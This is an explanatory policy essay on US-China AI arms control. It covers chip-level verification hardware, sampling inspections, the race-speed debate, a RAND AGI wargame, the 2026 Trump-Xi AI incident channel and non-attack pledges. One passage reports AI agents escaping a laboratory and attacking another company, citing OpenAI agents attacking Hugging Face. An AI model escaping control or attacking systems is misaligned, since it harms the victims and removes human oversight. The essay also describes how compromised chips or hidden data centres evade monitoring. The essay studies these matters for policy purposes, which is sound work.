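Hardware might provide some of the filtering that Daley wants. The start-up Lucid Computing is developing software for a sealed-off part of an AI chip, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models* (2026). The software would check whether the chip was running a particular model or training a new one, then report only a yes or a no. Another company, Amodo Design, repeats parts of a data centre's work and compares the results to confirm that the centre is running an approved model. Both methods need the cooperation of whoever owns the chips, and neither can find a hidden data centre. RAND researchers think a full picture would take at least six layers of checks, including network monitoring, interviews with staff, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary spying.

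*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a more ambitious proposal, in which each advanced chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This processor could report what the chip had done and prevent it from breaking agreed rules. Rivals would need to trust the design, watch the factories and keep a register of chips, including older ones that lack the device.

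Trust will be hard to establish. China has been wary of such technology since 2025, when American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and switching them off remotely. Suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards will make it harder. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each build a processor for the same device, which would lock itself if the two processors produced different outputs. Each side would then have to trust only its own processor and the enclosure around both.

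Inspectors would also take some finished devices apart. If they tested one in every 1,000 and an attacker had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one. This is a reasonable defence against a country that wants to train a large model in secret, because the country would need to tamper with many chips. But a thief might need only one compromised chip to copy a model, and the inspectors would have a 0.1 per cent chance of testing it.

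Parts of this technology already exist, since companies sell security chips for other purposes. Aarne and Petrie think most of these chips are not secure enough for an agreement between hostile states. In June 2026 the American government still considered verification tools too immature to support an international treaty.

### Would a faster race be safer?

If better monitoring is years away, perhaps governments should try to shorten the period when they need it most. In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps sees the ambiguous years before AGI as the main danger. She compares them to the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty led the nuclear rivals into repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks fast and reasonably open development would reduce the uncertainty around AI. AGI might then help rivals simulate a crisis and see how the other side would interpret a blockade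 or sanctions.

Brundage thinks speed is the danger because it encourages developers to cut corners and gives governments less time to set up safeguards. He is especially worried about a "flash war", in which automated military systems respond to each other so quickly that they do serious harm before anyone can intervene. Cold War rivals took many years to develop stable habits of deterrence, but AI could change the balance of power between countries in weeks or months.

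A shorter race reduces the total risk only if it doesn't raise the yearly risk too much. In the earlier example of a long standoff, a 3 per cent yearly risk came to about 26 per cent over ten years. A race that took three years but raised the yearly risk to 10 per cent would carry a total risk of about 27 per cent, so it would be no safer.

Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, and a close race gives each side more reason to hide its work. She recognises this, and expects that China in particular might prefer secrecy. In 2025, she placed AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. AI's rapid gains in hacking ability during 2026 fit his forecast better than hers. Kreps and Brundage both want developers to publish more about their models and governments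 to track compute, which would be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

### Responding to a rumoured moonshot

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise that explored how American officials might respond to uncertain intelligence about AGI. Participants advised the president. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion trying to build AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company announced that it had reached what it called AGI and asked the government for support.

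Participants had to decide whether 12 months was realistic and whether the company had built what it claimed. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly and to judge whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. The announcement was hard to assess even though the company was American, which suggests that better spying on China would solve only part of the problem.

Without firm answers, participants relied heavily on what they already believed. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage favoured aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Participants more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. The exercises make it easy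 to imagine two advisers reading the same report and recommending opposite policies, but can't predict what a real president would do.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk but have committed to very little. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the American text beside a nearly identical one from China's State Council. The American version calls the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese version calls it AI. This difference could complicate verification, where Panda warns that definitions are critical.

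Both texts set the next exchange on AI for November at the latest, when Trump and Xi were due to meet at a summit in Shenzhen. Neither text defines an incident, specifies what the governments would tell each other or gives a date for opening the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, by China's account, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

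Xi and Trump went further in their spoken remarks, but in different directions. Xi said at the White House that AI should always remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump told reporters that the United States would not slow down, and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Daley expects this attitude from a country that thinks its lead will last.

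| Date | Subject | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Both governments' written accounts |
| September 2026 | Plan for a memorandum on military crisis communications | China's written account |
| September 2026 | Keeping AI under human control | Xi's spoken remarks |

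None of these commitments includes inspections, but the incident channel could still be valuable. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack, though Beijing might not believe it. Brundage cautions that hotlines may be too slow for a conflict between automated systems unless governments have prepared for such a conflict.

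### Promises without full verification

Some promises need much less checking than a limit on training. Mazarr has proposed that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. A missile strike on a data centre would be noticed without inspectors. India and Pakistan made a similar promise about their nuclear facilities in 1988, and they exchange lists of the protected sites every January. Under an AI version, the two countries would have to reveal where their protected data centres were, but the largest ones are difficult to hide anyway.

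Such a pledge would do less to prevent secret sabotage, since a government that broke it might never get caught. It could discourage an open attack by making the attacker look worse to other countries. In the previous section's example, a rival expected to gain 40 from striking exposed data centres and to lose 30. The pledge would prevent the strike if the rival would lose more than another 10 in trade or reputation by breaking it. It probably wouldn't restrain a government that feared for its survival. It also conflicts with MAIM, because a government can't credibly promise never to attack AI projects while threatening to sabotage them.

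Rivals could also adopt norms about how their armed forces use AI. CNAS (2022) considers a ban on all military AI infeasible but thinks governments could restrict particular uses. Such restrictions have a mixed record. Countries have so far respected the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, but attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities failed. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) notes that restraint has sometimes succeeded without a legally binding treaty.

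The strongest military powers have been reluctant to support even voluntary principles. In February 2026, only 35 of the more than 80 countries at a summit in Spain endorsed a non-binding declaration on military AI, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*. Some governments feared that if they limited themselves, less scrupulous rivals would get ahead.

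Unverified promises are most likely to last when each side would want to keep them anyway. No president gains much from letting software decide on a nuclear launch, so a president gives up little by promising to keep people in charge, and officers can cite that promise if somebody later proposes automating the decision. A pledge to stop a promising training run is much harder to trust, because a country might gain a great deal by secretly breaking it. Governments could start with something in between, such as reporting serious accidents. Admitting an embarrassing failure that the other side hadn't noticed would be better evidence of good faith than another statement about human control.
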